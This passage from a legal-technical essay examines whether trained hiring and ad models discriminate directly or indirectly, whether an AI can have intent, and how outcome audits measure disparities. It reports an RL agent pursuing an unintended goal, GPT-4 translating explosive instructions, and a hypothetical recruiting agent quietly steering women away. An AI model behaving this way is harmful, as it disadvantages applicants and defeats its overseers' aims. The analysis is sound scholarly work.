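The résumés given to Amazon's tool contained many clues to an applicant's sex, so the tool could discriminate by sex without a field for it. Weerts and colleagues, drawing on work by Michael Tschantz, distinguish two senses in which such a clue can be a proxy. Proxy capacity is how well someone could reconstruct the protected characteristic from the feature. Proxy use is how much the feature drives the model's predictions. Photographs of faces have a high proxy capacity for skin color, but a model given such photographs doesn't necessarily use skin color to make its predictions.

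In the original hiring example, the reverse is true. The model interviews the 320 people with unbroken employment records and nobody else, so its use of that feature is total. But the capacity is low. Guessing "group A" for every unbroken record and "group B" for everyone else would be right for 200 people in group A and 380 in group B, or 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Average measures of capacity can mislead. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in a standard data set of 48,842 people drawn from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, which on their scale is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when they are interchangeable. A person's relationship to the head of the household scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex. That average is low even though two of the categories, "husband" and "wife", predict a person's sex almost perfectly.

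A strong correlation isn't always enough for a court, either. Everyone from Laos in the same data belongs to the category "Asian or Pacific Islander", though that is only 23 people. The EU's Court of Justice, however, has refused to presume someone's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz think it also matters why a proxy works. They reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features that predict an outcome because of their link to the protected characteristic. For instance, an insurer might learn that members of a support group for Huntington's disease have high medical costs. Membership predicts costs only because it is linked to the gene. A hiring model, by contrast, might use applicants' vocabulary because it signals education. If educated people are less often religious, the model will disadvantage believers, but religion isn't what makes vocabulary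 useful. Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary disparate impact. Their distinction is clear in principle, but applying it requires knowing why a feature predicts the outcome, and developers often don't.

### When nobody wanted the model to use race

Suppose that the two groups in the hiring example differ by race, and that the applications also include names and addresses. The model learns from the old managers' decisions to interview everyone with an unbroken record who seems to belong to group A, but only three in four of those who seem to belong to group B. Group B gets 90 interviews instead of 120. Nobody wrote the penalty, asked for it or knew about it, but 30 people lost an interview they would have gotten with the same record if they had seemed to belong to group A.

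One reading is that the model is a neutral practice, like Duke Power's diploma rule, because the employer applies the same software to everyone. This would be disparate impact, and the employer could try to justify the practice as a business necessity. The other reading is that the model made the decision partly on the basis of race. That would be disparate treatment, and business necessity would be no defense.

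Xiang and Raji favor something close to the neutral-practice reading. They see intent as a human trait that an algorithm cannot have by itself, so they dispute engineers' habit of defining disparate treatment as the use of a protected characteristic in a model. They doubt that disparate treatment applies to the nonhuman parts of a system.

Banks and colleagues also place such cases under disparate impact, mainly because they expect the alternatives to fail in court. A developer's or employer's intent is hard to prove when nobody can explain the model. The Supreme Court also defines racial classification so formally that using a model to reconstruct race from other data probably doesn't meet the definition. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Court treated a prosecutor's reason for rejecting Latino jurors as race neutral even though it might exclude Latinos disproportionately. Justice O'Connor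 added that a reason isn't racial merely because it correlates with race, however closely. Banks and colleagues regret this result because they think disparate-impact law is the main remedy for such harms but is growing weaker.

*Hernandez* seems a weaker precedent for this case than for the example of the lender whose model penalizes shopping at certain stores. In *Hernandez*, the prosecutor gave a reason other than race, and the courts believed him. But the 30 people in group B had the same records as people who got interviews, and the only thing that counted against them was what their names and addresses suggested about their race.

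### Can the model count as the decision-maker?

The most detailed technical argument for disparate treatment comes from a study of models trained to be fair. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to label photographs of faces, for example as attractive or not. The training objective penalized any difference between groups in how often people got the label. Once trained, the networks received only the photograph, with no separate input for sex or age.

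The networks achieved more equal rates by encoding group membership more clearly. Lohaus and colleagues repeated the training for 72 combinations of a label and a protected characteristic, using 12 penalty strengths for each. In 71 of the 72, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected characteristic easier to read from the network's internal state. In one task, they could recover a person's sex with 98% accuracy.

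They then tested whether this awareness affected decisions. They imitated each network with a formula that combines two scores. The score f(x) estimates whether the face deserves the label, and g(x) estimates which group the person belongs to:

say yes if f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂ > 0

a₁ and a₂ are the values that make the formula best match the network's decisions. If a₁ isn't zero, two people with the same f(x) can get different answers because they appear to belong to different groups. To measure this, Lohaus and colleagues replaced each person's g(x) with a typical value for the other group and left f(x) unchanged. In the fairest networks that predicted attractiveness, this changed up to 30% of the decisions. Retraining a network from a different random start changed about 7%. When the label was "smiling", the penalty had reduced the gap only slightly and the swap changed few decisions,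 so it was hard to say whether the network treated the sexes differently.

The swap tests an imperfect imitation of the network, so the experiment can show that the network probably treated some people differently because of their apparent sex, but it can't identify any particular person who was.

Lohaus and colleagues build a legal argument on this. Courts treat inferring someone's race from a photograph the same as reading it from a form. The two-score formula explicitly adjusts people's results by group, which Title VII forbids for employment tests. A network that makes the same decisions should therefore get the same legal treatment, even if nobody can see the adjustment inside it. They conclude that some popular methods for making models fairer are likely to be unlawful in many situations in the United States, and they want the law changed to permit these methods.

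The argument is good for the models in the experiments but less convincing for the hiring model. When an employer has systematically favored similar people of another race, courts accept that as evidence of what some person was thinking. The experiments involved such a person, a developer who chose a penalty that compares groups. In the hiring example, we already know how the pattern arose, and the explanation doesn't involve a motive of whoever trained the model.

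The best American support for treating the model as the decision-maker may be *Johnson Controls*, where the company's explicit rule about women made its motive irrelevant. The question is then whether a model's parameters can be the explicit terms of a policy. They determine who gets an interview, just as a written rule would. But Johnson Controls knew the terms of its rule, while an employer that adopts a model may never have looked at the model's terms. An American court seems unlikely to call those terms explicit until somebody has found them.

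Once somebody has looked, the two readings differ little. An employer that learns about the 30 lost interviews and keeps the model knowingly applies a racial penalty. That resembles the pension rule in *Manhart* more than the veterans' preference in *Feeney*, because the rule itself distinguishes between the groups. The readings differ most for employers that never looked, and treating the model as a neutral practice gives those employers a reason to avoid looking.

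### The European argument for direct discrimination

European law can more easily treat a model as discriminating directly, because direct discrimination there doesn't require intent. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have focused too narrowly on indirect discrimination, and that some bias in widely used algorithms might be direct. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth describes two ways this can happen.

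A criterion can be inherently discriminatory, as pregnancy was in *Dekker*. If a model gives a lower score for the name of a girls' school than for that of a boys' school, Kelly-Lyth would call that direct discrimination. An employer that deducted five points for a girls' school on a paper form would be liable regardless of what the person adding up the scores was thinking, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason to treat software differently.

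The difficulty is deciding how close the link has to be. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James*, everyone who paid at the swimming pool because of the different pension ages was a man. The employment-gap criterion fails this test because 300 of the 680 people it excluded were in group A.

The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. It held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of religious, political or philosophical belief is not direct discrimination on grounds of religion. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require head coverings, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. A combination of features can also identify a protected group. Having attended a former boys' school that now admits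 girls is weak evidence of a person's sex, but combined with an age above 50 it may pick out only men. A model can contain many such combinations, and it is unclear how many a court would be willing to examine.

Direct discrimination can also be subjective, when a protected characteristic influences a decision-maker's mind, consciously or not. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth extend this to a model that favors one group's traits because it learned from biased people's decisions. They regard that as equivalent to implicit bias. On this view, the model that penalizes names and addresses discriminates directly. The original model, which used only employment records, might also do so if the old managers had valued those records out of bias against group B.

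The theory is appealing because it stops an employer from turning direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by training a model on it, but it is hard to apply. In one of Kelly-Lyth's examples, a model favors slow speech and active verbs because they predict sales. If these traits predict sales only because clients like dealing with men, and men more often talk that way, then the model is close to predicting who is a man. Someone has to decide whether the model has learned merit or the clients' prejudice. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought it arguable that a perfect proxy learned by a model amounts to direct discrimination, but knew of no court ruling on the point.

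Some learned failures fit neither version. A facial recognition system may work badly for Black women because its training photographs contained few of them. It doesn't penalize a proxy, and it didn't learn from anyone's dislike. Kelly-Lyth thinks it would be artificial to deny that these women lose out because of their race and sex, but existing interpretations of direct discrimination don't seem to cover such cases.

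### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers have tried to make these distinctions precise with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, Lam (2024) draws an arrow directly from the protected characteristic to the decision and treats harm along it as disparate treatment. Harm could support a disparate-impact claim if it instead runs through an intermediate factor, such as qualifications, that shapes the data the model receives.

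The model that uses names and addresses has both kinds of effect. Write D(g, r) for the interview rate when the model treats people as members of group g and they have the employment records typical of group r. The interview rate is 40% for group A and 18% for group B, and the gap of 22 points divides like this:

- Indirect effect, through employment records: D(A, A) − D(A, B) = 40% − 24% = 16 points
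- Direct effect, through the penalty: D(A, B) − D(B, B) = 24% − 18% = 6 points

The gap can be divided in more than one way. Measured on group A's records, the same penalty accounts for D(A, A) − D(B, A) = 40% − 30% = 10 points, which leaves 12 for the records. The penalty has a larger effect when more people have records that would otherwise earn an interview. An expert who testified that disparate treatment accounts for 6 points of the gap would be choosing one division, and the data don't determine which one to choose.

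The arithmetic also doesn't measure intention. The direct effect is the same whether a bigot typed in the penalty or the model learned it. Redlining by neighborhood has no direct effect on such a graph, since race affects the decision only through the address, but it can be fully deliberate. A court may also call discrimination direct when the path is indirect. In *James*, sex affected the price of a swim only through the pension age, and the House of Lords held that the discrimination was direct.

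A real cause can also be legally irrelevant. In a British case that Weerts and colleagues describe, an employer dismissed a woman after her romantic relationship with her manager ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. The tribunal held that the employer dismissed her because of the breakup, and that her sex was only part of the background.

Even people who agree on the arrows may disagree about which of them are unfair. If gaps in employment reflect people's own choices, the 16 points may look like a fair result. If the gaps reflect earlier discrimination, a model will pass that discrimination on even if it never uses race. Lam thinks people on the political right tend toward the first view and people on the left toward the second. Some philosophers reject the exercise altogether. Although courts routinely imagine changing a person's race and holding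 everything else fixed, these philosophers doubt that anyone can do so, because race is partly a matter of where people live and how others treat them.

In 2019 the US housing department proposed a simpler rule, which would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they didn't use protected characteristics or close proxies. Xiang and Raji object that omitting a variable doesn't rule out a causal connection. The health algorithm illustrates their point, since its harm came from what it was built to predict and not from any particular input.

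### Job ads on Facebook

European authorities have had to classify a real learned system. Facebook's software predicts which users will respond to an ad and tends to show it to them. If women have clicked on receptionist ads more often than men have, a new receptionist ad may go mostly to women, even though the employer never asked for that.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook, had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Both bodies classified the practice as indirect discrimination. Neither is a court, and the Dutch institute's rulings are not binding.

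The neutral-practice classification is easier to prove, because complainants need figures on who saw the ads but don't need to show which inputs the model used. Under the argument in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, the same system might be discriminating directly if it chose the audience by sex or by a near-perfect proxy, and Meta would then have had almost no opportunity to justify it. So the Dutch and French decisions are evidence that regulators find the neutral-practice reading workable, but they don't refute the direct-discrimination reading.

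The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, filed the American suit against Meta in the District of Columbia in February 2025. It alleges that Facebook showed ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public universities disproportionately to white users. The District's Human Rights Act covers practices with a discriminatory effect as well as deliberate discrimination, so the center doesn't have to prove that anyone at Meta intended this. With the old "ethnic affinity" exclusions, by contrast, an advertiser had to select the group to exclude.

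### Protected groups, comparisons and excuses

The legal and technical categories overlap, but the legal ones apply to far fewer failures. Discrimination law covers only disadvantages tied to a protected characteristic. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, failed without disadvantaging any group. Even when a model sorts people unfairly, the law may not protect the group it disadvantages. Banks and colleagues warn that models will create groups nobody specified in advance, perhaps based on people's web browsers or apartment numbers. A borrower who pays more because of their browser has no discrimination claim unless browser choice correlates with race, sex or another protected characteristic.

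Whether bias is illegal also depends on the setting. After the lawsuits, Facebook restricted demographic targeting for ads about housing, jobs and credit, but not for other ads. Xiang and Raji point out that bias in most advertising isn't generally illegal in the United States, even if it is objectionable.

A legal claim also depends on a comparison with other people, real or imagined, while a specified or learned failure is judged against what the designers wanted. A model can therefore discriminate without malfunctioning. An engineer could reasonably say that nothing went wrong with the lender's model that Banks and colleagues describe, unless the specification included equal treatment.

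Finally, the law sometimes permits the harm. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, expects employers will usually be able to justify an accurate model under European law, because no human method will match its accuracy. Kelly-Lyth is more skeptical. A model may accurately predict who gets promoted at a company whose managers favor men, but its accuracy then reflects their bias. A court could require the employer to explain why the features the model relies on are relevant to the job.

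Kelly-Lyth also imagines two employers whose managers give women lower ratings. One replaces the managers' ratings with a model that is still biased against women, but less so. The other keeps using the managers' ratings because it has heard that algorithms can be biased. The first employer can probably justify using the model if it is otherwise suitable and no less-biased option is available. The second never deployed a biased model, but it may still lose in court if it does nothing else about its managers' bias.

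## Can a trained model have an intention of its own?

A court can ask what a hiring manager was trying to do by rejecting an applicant. Some lawyers think that when a trained model rejects an applicant, this question makes sense only for the people who built or used the model. Others think something in the model can play the role that intention plays in a human decision, whether or not the model is aware of anything.

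### The case for saying no

In Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination* (2024), the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains describes intent as an expression of will that we ascribe to human beings, while machines "simply do what their designers and operators instruct them to do". Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin likewise describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues that AI does harm only through the ways people apply it, and that calling it "autonomous" can mislead anyone judging whether existing liability rules for accidents are adequate.

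In *When Machines Discriminate*, Bains points out that developers don't deliberately design most AI systems to discriminate, and he concludes that victims need disparate-impact law. But his premise that AI systems only follow instructions is too strong. Nobody instructed the CoinRun agent to run past the coin, and it was rewarded only for reaching the coin. A defender of Bains could drop the premise and keep the conclusion, since the system didn't necessarily intend behavior that nobody asked for.

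Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, agrees that computer programs have no intent, but worries about the legal consequences. With ordinary software, a court can often find the intent of the person behind it. The trader Michael Coscia was convicted of "spoofing", placing orders only to move the market and then canceling them, after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act like a decoy. A neural network told only to maximize profit might also learn to manipulate prices, but no programmer could testify that anyone had asked it to.

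Bathaee also imagines a judge who relies on a program trained on years of past sentences. If those sentences were racially biased, the program may learn to give great weight to zip codes that correlate with race. A defendant could show a pattern of unequal sentences, but under *Washington v. Davis* would also have to prove a discriminatory purpose. The judge had none, and in Bathaee's view the program can't have one. Even a rough ranking of the program's inputs by importance might not help the defendant, because a zip code could decide one case and make no difference in the next.

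Emails might still reveal why officials chose the opaque program. But if the emails showed only that officials knew about the pattern, Bathaee's defendant would probably lose under *Feeney*. As a remedy, Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Courts would still ask what people intended when they used AI only as an aid. When the AI acted on its own, liability would depend more on how transparent it was, what limits its users set and how closely they watched it.

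### Intention as a role

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), reply that the law has never needed to look inside a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who claimed he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke had to go through with the sale, because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' mental states to them. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts can use it for AI without deciding whether AI is conscious. They propose five factors:

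- **Autonomy and initiative:** the system chooses its own means under a broad instruction.
- **Goal persistence:** it adapts to obstacles and keeps working toward the same end.
- **Inducement of reliance:** its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** nobody can reconstruct how it produced its behavior.
- **Deployment context:** it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

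None of this would make an AI system a legal person. A court would attribute the system's conduct to the company behind it, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. Gervais and Nay compare this with the law on animals, under which owners pay for some of the harm their animals do, whatever the animals intended. One important difference, in their view, is that nobody designed the animal's objectives.

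Researchers also tested goal persistence by asking an AI agent, in 50 trials, to build a small web server with a login system while they sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never simply repeated a failed command. It finished most often when all four kinds of obstacle were present, apparently because it abandoned the broken tools and started over, sometimes in another programming language. Courts often treat that kind of adaptation in a person as evidence of purpose.

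The experiment is good evidence that the agent pursued a goal, but the goal came from the prompt, so it doesn't show that training can give a system a purpose that no one supplied. The last three factors don't concern goals, since a children's chatbot could be opaque, trusted and risky without aiming at anything. Opacity, trust and risk are reasons to hold somebody responsible. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify attributing intent for particular legal purposes without establishing it as a fact about the machine, so their view is compatible with much of what Bains believes. Disagreeing with him about the machine itself would require a definition of intention that a system could meet or fail.

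### Would the agent still bother?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) offers a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants with the intention of making them grow, since she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

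The formal version assumes that the agent assigns a utility, a number measuring how much it values a result, to each way things could turn out. Suppose it takes action a when it could have taken action a′. It intends to affect outcome O if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′, with O held at the value a would have given it

If the agent would get O without choosing a, then a′ is at least as good as a, so O was what made a worth choosing. If one outcome isn't enough to satisfy the inequality, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that is. Ward and colleagues give the example of a donor who wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction. She would keep the money if she could have only one of these. She intends all three, but not the charity's newsletter that comes with them. This resembles the rule that a protected trait need only be "a motivating factor"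 in an employer's decision.

Now take an agent in a CoinRun level where the coin lies at the far right. Suppose that running there costs 1 unit of utility. One agent values the coin at 10 and nothing else, and another values reaching the end at 10 and nothing else:

| What happens | Utility if it values the coin | Utility if it values the end |
|---|---|---|
| It runs right | 9 | 9 |
| It stays put, and someone hands it the coin | 10 | 0 |
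| It stays put, and something carries it to the end | 10 | 10 |

Both agents run right in training. The first would stay where it is if someone handed it the coin, so it intends to get the coin. It also intends to reach the end, but only as a means, because the coin is there. The second agent would run even if it already had the coin, so it intends to reach the end, and getting the coin is a side effect.

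Nobody can read utilities like these off a neural network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behavior. They apply it to the CoinRun agents. The original agent still headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so getting the coin was not its intention, or at least not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end, so that agent did intend to get the coin. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the original agent ran through it, which suggests that it didn't intend to reach the wall either.

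Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always takes the best available action, however its situation changes, and changes its behavior only when it gains from the change. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, if at all.

### Means and side effects

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so under Ward and colleagues' definition he doesn't intend to destroy it. In law, the answer depends on the kind of case. If Alice sued Bob for damages, she could establish intent by showing that he was substantially certain the car would burn. For discrimination by governments, *Feeney* takes a narrower view of intent, as Ward and colleagues' definition does.

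The test also explains how someone can discriminate without disliking anyone. Suppose an employer has a rule that keeps women out of sales jobs because its clients prefer dealing with men. It wouldn't bother with the rule if no women were going to apply. Excluding women is its means of pleasing clients, and it intends the means as well as the end.

Whether someone intends an outcome can depend on how finely the outcomes are described. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander doesn't intend the man's death, because diverting the trolley would save the five even if the man survived. In another version, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The bystander then intends the man's death if the hit and the death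 are a single variable, but intends only the hit if they are separate variables. The employer's lawyer could similarly say that the employer meant to have no women on the sales floor but never meant to harm women, though Title VII doesn't excuse an employer on that ground.

The definitions fit much less well when the law objects to the ground for a decision rather than its aim. In *Manhart*, the department that charged women more for their pensions was presumably trying to balance its fund, not to make women poorer. The hiring model that penalized names and addresses is an even clearer case. If someone guaranteed that the 30 people in group B would get no interview whatever their scores, the model would score them exactly as before, because its input would be the same. By the behavioral test, it therefore has no intentions about them, even though it penalized them for their apparent race.

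### Bias that people learn without endorsing

Long before employers used trained models, American lawyers were arguing about bias that people learn without endorsing it. In *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection* (1987), Charles Lawrence argued that Americans absorb racist beliefs from a shared culture, often without knowing it, so looking for conscious purpose misses much of the problem. He wanted judges in constitutional cases to ask whether the culture attaches racial meaning to what a government did. One of his examples was Memphis, which closed a street where a white neighborhood met a Black one. The Supreme Court still requires proof of discriminatory purpose in these cases.

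Linda Hamilton Krieger's *The Content of Our Categories* (1995) applied research in cognitive psychology to discrimination by employers. The research showed that people sort others into categories automatically, and that the categories then distort what they notice and remember. A supervisor may rate a Black employee lower and sincerely believe the reasons he gives. The pretext test is badly suited to such cases because it is designed to detect lies, and the supervisor isn't lying. Krieger proposed that employees should have to prove only that a protected trait helped cause the decision, not that anyone meant to discriminate.

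Courts have partly accepted her view. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact challenges to supervisors' subjective judgments, partly because suits over intentional discrimination might not address subconscious stereotypes. A year later, in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, it considered the case of Ann Hopkins, whose accounting firm had put off making her a partner after colleagues complained about her manner. One advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Four justices wrote that an employer who acts on the belief that a woman can't or mustn't be aggressive has acted because of her sex.

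A federal court of appeals was more explicit in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), where a Black employee blamed her layoff on a supervisor's biased evaluations. The court held that evaluations can be discriminatory whether the employer consciously based them on race or relied on unthinking stereotypes. Such bias can be hard to prove. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), an expert testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to sex bias, but he couldn't say whether stereotypes determined 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions. The Supreme Court gave his testimony no weight and refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class.

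A model that learned a racial penalty from past managers resembles the supervisor in *Kodak*. Each picked up a pattern from its surroundings, never endorsed it, and applied it to particular people. The obvious difference is that the supervisor is a person, whose actions the employer already answers for. But these cases show that some courts require only that a trait influence the decision-maker's judgment. That is a weaker requirement than intent, so the cases don't show that biased supervisors intend to discriminate, either in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense or in any ordinary one. A court willing to apply the same requirement to a model wouldn't have to decide whether the model intends anything.

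### Thermostats and rival goals

A thermostat set to 20°C leaves the heating off if sunshine keeps the room at that temperature. Its behavior changes once the outcome is guaranteed, so under the behavioral definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, but they argue that it is more appropriate the better a system can be modeled as a rational agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" Gervais and Nay adopt, also thought there was no magic moment in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents the world.

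A difference of degree can still be large. A thermostat has one way of reaching its target, and if someone disconnects the heater, it keeps sending the same signal. The agent that built web servers found new methods when the old ones failed. The number of different obstacles a system can get around to reach the same outcome might be a fair measure of how much the word "intention" adds to a description of it. But Bains has a point that passing the behavioral test can't by itself show that a model has a will, since a thermostat passes too.

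It is also hard to tell which goal a system has. The two agents in the table behave identically until someone separates the coin from the end of the level, and each experiment can distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behavior in it. With a language model, the experimenter usually guarantees an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, which can change other things too.

Sometimes the method gives a sensible answer. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know about chewing aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

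Then they asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the text was until it read the extra sentence, in which case teaching the user was unintentional. Or it may have recognized the text from the start, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. The two conversations aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

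The analyst also has to choose what to compare an action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another that pays the same and pleases his parents. If the money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3, pleasing them 2, and the effort of working is worth -1 to him, his choice is worth 7 and the other job 6. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because neither is worth 7 by itself. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model of a situation is right.

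Juries also face rival explanations. In *Hicks*, the campaign against the supervisor might have been racially motivated or merely personal. But jurors know a good deal about what people usually want, and nobody has comparable experience with trained models. A single model can also behave as if it had opposite goals. The small language model trained to imitate "Alice" and "Bob" would answer a question as one character and refuse it as the other. It seems safer to attribute a goal to a model in a particular setting than to the model in general.

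### What would follow for each side

If Bains is right, anyone alleging intentional discrimination by a model has to find a person who intended it, which is already difficult. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* dismissed the intentional discrimination claim in 2024 because there was too little sign of discriminatory intent, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Bains's view would therefore leave most claims of discrimination by models to disparate-impact law, which the federal government is trying to abolish. If it succeeds, an employer that never examines how its model makes decisions may face little risk from either kind of claim.

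The denial doesn't rule out blame, however. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention:

degree of blame = (added probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the better action) / N

N is a number larger than any action's cost, and the larger it is, the less expense counts as an excuse. Suppose an untested screener has a 60% chance of unjustly excluding people, testing would cut that to 10%, testing costs 2 and N is 10. The employer's degree of blame for skipping the test is (0.6 − 0.1) × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.4, even though it intended no harm. Sincerely believing that the screener was safe doesn't remove the blame, because the formula can use the probabilities the employer should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the similar example of a doctor who was too lazy to read the warnings about a drug.

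In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose strict or no-fault liability for accidents where nobody can separate what a person contributed from what a machine did. This approach avoids the question of intention, but courts can't avoid that question in equal protection cases, where the purpose is part of the wrong.

The functional view would matter most for agents that plan. Suppose a company tells a recruiting agent to hire salespeople whom clients will buy from. The agent finds that clients buy more from men and starts offering interview times that women are more likely to turn down. It stops doing this when no women apply. Nobody at the company asked for this or knew about it. If Bains is right, the women therefore need a disparate-impact claim, and the company may defend the practice as a business necessity. If courts attributed the agent's purpose to the company,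 as they would a human recruiter's, the company would lose that defense. The women would still have to prove what the agent was trying to do, and the company would no doubt propose another goal that fits the same behavior.

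## What can be learned from outcomes alone?

The women in the recruiting example would struggle to prove what the agent was trying to do, but they could count who got interviews. Disparate-impact cases begin with such a count and then turn to the employer's justification and possible alternatives, without requiring anyone to decide whether a model can intend anything.

### Measuring the gap

In the original hiring example, 200 of the 500 people in group A (40%) and 120 of the 500 in group B (24%) got interviews. The simplest way to judge the gap is to divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. Group B would need 160 interviews to reach 0.80.

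A significance test asks a different question, which is how easily chance could have produced the gap. If the employer had picked its 320 interviewees without regard to group, each group's expected rate would be 32%. The difference between the two rates would vary around zero by roughly one standard error:

standard error = √[0.32 × 0.68 × (1/500 + 1/500)] ≈ 0.0295

The actual difference is 0.16, or about 5.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is suspicious, and courts still use this as a rough guide.

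The two measures can disagree, as some invented cases show:

| People in each group | Interview rates | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (original screener) | 40% and 24% | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 500 (retrained screener) | 34% and 30% | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 40% and 24% | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 40% and 39% | 0.98 | 3.2 |

Chance could explain the ratio when each group has 50 people, even though the ratio looks bad. It is an unlikely explanation when each group has 50,000, but the gap is small. The guidelines allow for both situations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has said that withdrawing the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them.

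Both measures also depend on whose results are combined. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Suppose a screener interviews 50% of group A and 20% of group B for office jobs, and does the reverse for warehouse jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, both groups have an overall interview rate of 35%, and the ratio between the rates is 1.0.

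### Are algorithms easier to test than people?

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that lawyers have it backwards when they worry, as they often do, that AI will make discrimination harder to prove. Nobody can fully explain how a complex model reaches its decisions, but nobody can look inside a hiring manager's head either, and disparate-impact law deals with that problem by examining results.

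Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms suit this method better than people do because algorithms are consistent, replicable and flat. An algorithm applies the same criteria to every résumé, while a manager's opinion may depend on the time of day or on the previous résumé. An expert can also rerun an algorithm with one input removed and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager. Kim and Eisler call an algorithm flat because it is a single process, without the overlapping motives, habits and office culture that make the causes of a person's decisions hard to separate.

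These properties help applicants meet the requirement to identify a particular employment practice. The women who sued Wal-Mart failed partly because thousands of managers each made their own decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the judge described Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" when allowing a nationwide collective action to proceed in 2025. An opaque model may even hurt the employer, which has to prove that the scores are job related and will find this hard if its own engineers can't explain them.

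Few people have won such cases, which is odd if all this is right. Kim and Eisler blame a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and they see only their own result. The man suing Workday applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour, but he couldn't see how other applicants had done. Kim and Eisler would let testers sue after submitting fictitious applications, make employers report outcomes by group, and give regulators the right to audit the totals.

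### An audit with 361,000 résumés

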